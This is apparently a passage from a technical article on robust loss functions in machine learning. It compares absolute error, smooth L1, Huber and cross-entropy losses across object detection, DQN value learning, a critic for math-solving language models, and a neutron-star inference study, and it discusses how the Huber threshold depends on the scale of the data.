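At weight 1, absolute error beats smooth L1 by 0.4 points, but doubling the weight removes the difference. Smooth L1 probably did worse at weight 1 because its gradients for well-placed boxes are small. When each loss uses its best weight, all six score between 36.8% and 37.4%. Raising the weight from 2 to 5 lowers the score with absolute error by 2.9 points, so a poor choice of weight lowers the score more than a poor choice of loss.

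Other studies also find small differences. *Libra R-CNN* (2019) gained 0.8 points of average precision from balanced L1, which gives well-placed boxes larger gradients than smooth L1 does. In a separate test, a higher loss weight alone added 0.5 points. In *Focal and Efficient IOU Loss for Accurate Bounding Box Regression* (2021), overlap losses improved a baseline of 35.9% by 0.6 to 1.1 points. These losses have an advantage because average precision depends on overlap. Yet *FQDet* (2022) scored 1.3 points higher with absolute error alone than with a mixture of absolute error and GIoU, an overlap loss.

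These experiments compare robust losses with one another or with overlap losses, so they can't show whether any of them improves on squared error, or by how much. They also don't establish how many training boxes are wrong, so it's impossible to tell whether a gain comes from resisting bad annotations or from a better balance between easy and hard examples. The wide use of smooth L1 shows only that good detectors can be trained with it.

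### Error clipping in DQN

A deep Q-network (DQN) estimates how much reward each action will eventually bring. For each recorded step, the training target is the reward received plus the network's slightly discounted estimate for the best next action. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the 2015 version clipped the difference between the target and the network's estimate to make training less sensitive to large errors, and modern implementations usually use the Huber loss.

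In this setting, a large residual can occur with good data, either because the network's estimates, including the one inside the target, are still poor or because something unexpected happened in the game. *Reinforcement-Learning-Guided Data-Driven Estimation of Spectral Properties of Stochastic Koopman Semigroups* (2025) trains its DQN with the Huber loss to guard against outliers during early exploration, and separately clips gradients to avoid exploding updates.

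The usual theory of the Huber loss does not directly apply to Q-learning. *Robust Losses for Learning Value Functions* (2022) points out that error clipping in Q-learning does not follow the gradient of any loss function, because the update treats the target as fixed even though the target depends on the network's estimates. This makes it hard to determine what solution training converges to. The paper therefore defines a proper Huber objective for value learning and derives a practical algorithm from it.

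In *Revisiting Rainbow*, Obando-Ceron and Castro (2020) questioned DQN's default Huber loss. They found that DQN did much better with squared error on four small control tasks and five miniature video games, and sometimes even beat Rainbow, an agent that adds six improvements to DQN.

CartPole, one of the control tasks, suggests a reason. The agent balances a pole and earns 1 point per step until the pole falls. If the network values a position at 50 and the pole falls on the next step, the target is 1 and the residual is −49. Huber loss with k = 1 reduces the size of the gradient from 49 to 1, even though the sample is correct and the agent most needs to learn about falls.

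Obando-Ceron and Castro also ran 60 Atari games with two optimisers, RMSProp and the newer Adam. With RMSProp, which the original DQN used, Huber loss tended to do better than squared error. But squared error with Adam did far better overall than Huber loss with RMSProp. They add that most Atari experiments already clip the rewards, which leaves fewer outliers for the loss to handle. Both optimisers adjust their steps to the recent size of the gradients, so exploding gradients alone do not readily explain why the ranking changes.

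*Fast and Data-Efficient Training of Rainbow* (2021) did not find squared error better than Huber loss for its agent. Quadrupling the learning rate made learning significantly faster and considerably improved the final results. Huber loss thus remained the usual choice for DQN, even though its advantage depends on the optimiser and may not exist.

### Rare large values

Limiting large residuals can also change which action looks best. Suppose that action A pays 10 with a probability of 10% and otherwise nothing, while action B always pays 0.5. On average A pays 1, twice as much as B. Absolute error estimates the median, which is 0 for A. Huber loss with k = 1 settles at the value v where the upward and downward pulls balance:

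0.1 × 1 = 0.9 × v, so v = 0.11.

The agent would choose B under either loss. Clipping the reward at 1 has almost the same effect, because the estimated value of A is then only 0.10 even with squared error.

Weather forecasting has similar cases. If a weather pattern brings 30 mm of rain with a probability of 20% and otherwise none, the average is 6 mm and the median is zero. A network trained with absolute error would forecast the median, so it would predict no rain every time this pattern appeared. Over 100 such days it would miss about 600 mm of rain.

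### Classification instead of regression

Some recent systems replace squared error in value learning with cross-entropy. They divide the range of possible values into bins and train the network to predict a probability for each. The value estimate is the average of the bin centres, weighted by these probabilities. *Stop Regressing* (2024) applied this approach to Atari games, chess, Wordle and robotic manipulation.

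The usual argument for the categorical loss is that it bounds the gradient. *XQC* (2025) proves that the gradient with respect to the network's outputs is bounded under cross-entropy and unbounded under squared error. This can't be the whole explanation, since Huber loss bounds the gradient too. *Relative Entropy Pathwise Policy Optimization* (2025) calls the categorical loss a crucial addition based on its own ablation, but that ablation compares it with squared error.

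Ayoub, Szepesvári and colleagues (2025) give a different reason in *Rectifying Regression in Reinforcement Learning*. They prove that a low mean absolute error in the value estimates controls the quality of the resulting decisions better than a low mean squared error does, and that cross-entropy is better aligned with reducing this absolute error. The error they consider is the distance between the estimates and the true average values. Their result does not cover training on observed rewards with absolute error, which would estimate medians instead of averages.

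*Start Classifying* (2026) tests the loss on language models trained to solve math problems. A solution earns a reward of 1 if its answer is correct and 0 otherwise. A second network, the critic, estimates an unfinished solution's chance of success, and training reinforces attempts whose reward exceeds that estimate. If the true chance is 10% and the critic estimates 30%, a success counts as +0.7 instead of +0.9, and a failure as −0.3 instead of −0.1.

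The main experiment used Qwen2.5-Math, a model with 7 billion parameters, and varied only the critic's training. Three versions used 101 bins. One-hot targets put all the probability in one bin, two-hot targets split it between two neighbouring bins, and HL-Gauss targets spread it over nearby bins in a bell shape. The table averages results over five sets of competition problems, with 256 attempts at each problem.

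| Critic | Correct attempts | Problems solved at least once |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 15.9% | 38.5% |
| Cross-entropy, success or failure | 15.5% | 45.7% |
| Cross-entropy, one-hot | 14.9% | 43.6% |
| Cross-entropy, two-hot | 17.6% | 45.0% |
| Cross-entropy, HL-Gauss | 18.7% | 48.1% |

The two classic motives for using a robust loss do not apply here. A program checks every answer, so wrong labels should be rare. Rewards and sensible estimates lie between 0 and 1, so no residual exceeds 1 and Huber loss with k = 1 would be the same as squared error. Absolute error would work poorly because it would push the estimate to 0 whenever failure was more likely than success. The paper attributes the gain to better-calibrated estimates, especially for solutions that were likely to fail.

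The size of the gain is uncertain. With the paper's settings, every target is exactly 0 or 1, so one-hot and two-hot targets should be almost the same, yet their results differ by 2.7 points. Much of HL-Gauss's 2.9-point lead over squared error may therefore be chance variation between training runs. However, HL-Gauss also raised a second model's share of correct attempts from 15.3% to 17.2%.

### Default thresholds

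Common software libraries set the threshold of the Huber loss to 1 by default. The effect of this threshold depends on the scale of the targets. A network that has learned only the average target has residuals with the same spread as the targets. If these residuals are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1, a residual has to be ten standard deviations from zero to reach the threshold. This practically never happens, so the loss is squared error. If the standard deviation is 100, then 99.2% of the residuals lie beyond the threshold, and the loss is almost absolute error.

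The forecast can therefore depend on the units of the data. In the rainfall example, Huber loss with k = 1 gives a forecast of 0.25 mm if the data are in millimetres and 2.5 mm if they are in centimetres. If they are in metres, no residual reaches the threshold and the forecast is the average, 6 mm. The same happens with a network that predicts molecular energies. With k = 1, an error of 0.1 electronvolts falls in the quadratic part of the loss, but the same error expressed as 9.6 kilojoules per mole falls in the linear part.

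Scaling the targets to a standard deviation of 1, as Girshick did, makes the default threshold reasonable at the start of training. As the network improves, its residuals shrink, and more of them fall in the quadratic part of the loss. *RetinaMask* (2019) notes that developers usually find the threshold by trial and error. Its detector adjusts the threshold during training, using the running mean and variance of the absolute residuals.

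### A threshold chosen from the data

After two neutron stars merge, the remnant emits gravitational waves whose spectrum depends on the properties of the stars. Pesios and Stergioulas (2026), in *Inferring Neutron-Star Properties from Post-merger Gravitational-wave Spectra with Neural Networks*, trained networks to estimate the stars' mass and two other properties from 77 simulated spectra. They set the Huber threshold to

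k = 1.5 × factor × MAD,

where MAD is the median absolute deviation of the target values. They tried whole-number factors from 1 to 6 and kept the ones that did best in validation. These were 2 for a network that predicted all three properties and 4 for a set of three separate networks.

This threshold scales with the units of the data, but it depends on the spread of the targets, when in theory it should depend on the spread of the noise. Pesios and Stergioulas call the rule heuristic and rely on the search over factors to compensate for the mismatch, which can be large. The masses in their dataset range from 1.2 to 1.55 times the mass of the sun, with a median of 1.325 and a MAD of about 0.05. A factor of 4 gives a threshold of about 0.29. Even a network that always predicted the median would have no residual above 0.225, so the Huber loss for the mass would in effect be squared error.

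That calculation assumes the threshold and the residuals are in the same units. But the networks train on masses rescaled to a standard deviation of 1, where a threshold of 0.29 corresponds to only about 0.02 solar masses. The typical error on held-out spectra was 0.064 solar masses, so many residuals would fall in the linear part of the loss. Anyone who copies such a rule has to calculate the MAD after rescaling the targets.

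The study does not measure whether the Huber loss helped. It compares network architectures, and the one that used squared or absolute error also differed in structure, training length and validation method. The simulated spectra contain no detector noise, so a large residual may well come from an unusual type of star. Pesios and Stergioulas also trained each network in two stages. In the second stage of the separate networks, they gave samples with small first-stage residuals up to eight times the weight of those with large ones. This weighting could reduce the influence of unusual stars far more than the Huber loss does.
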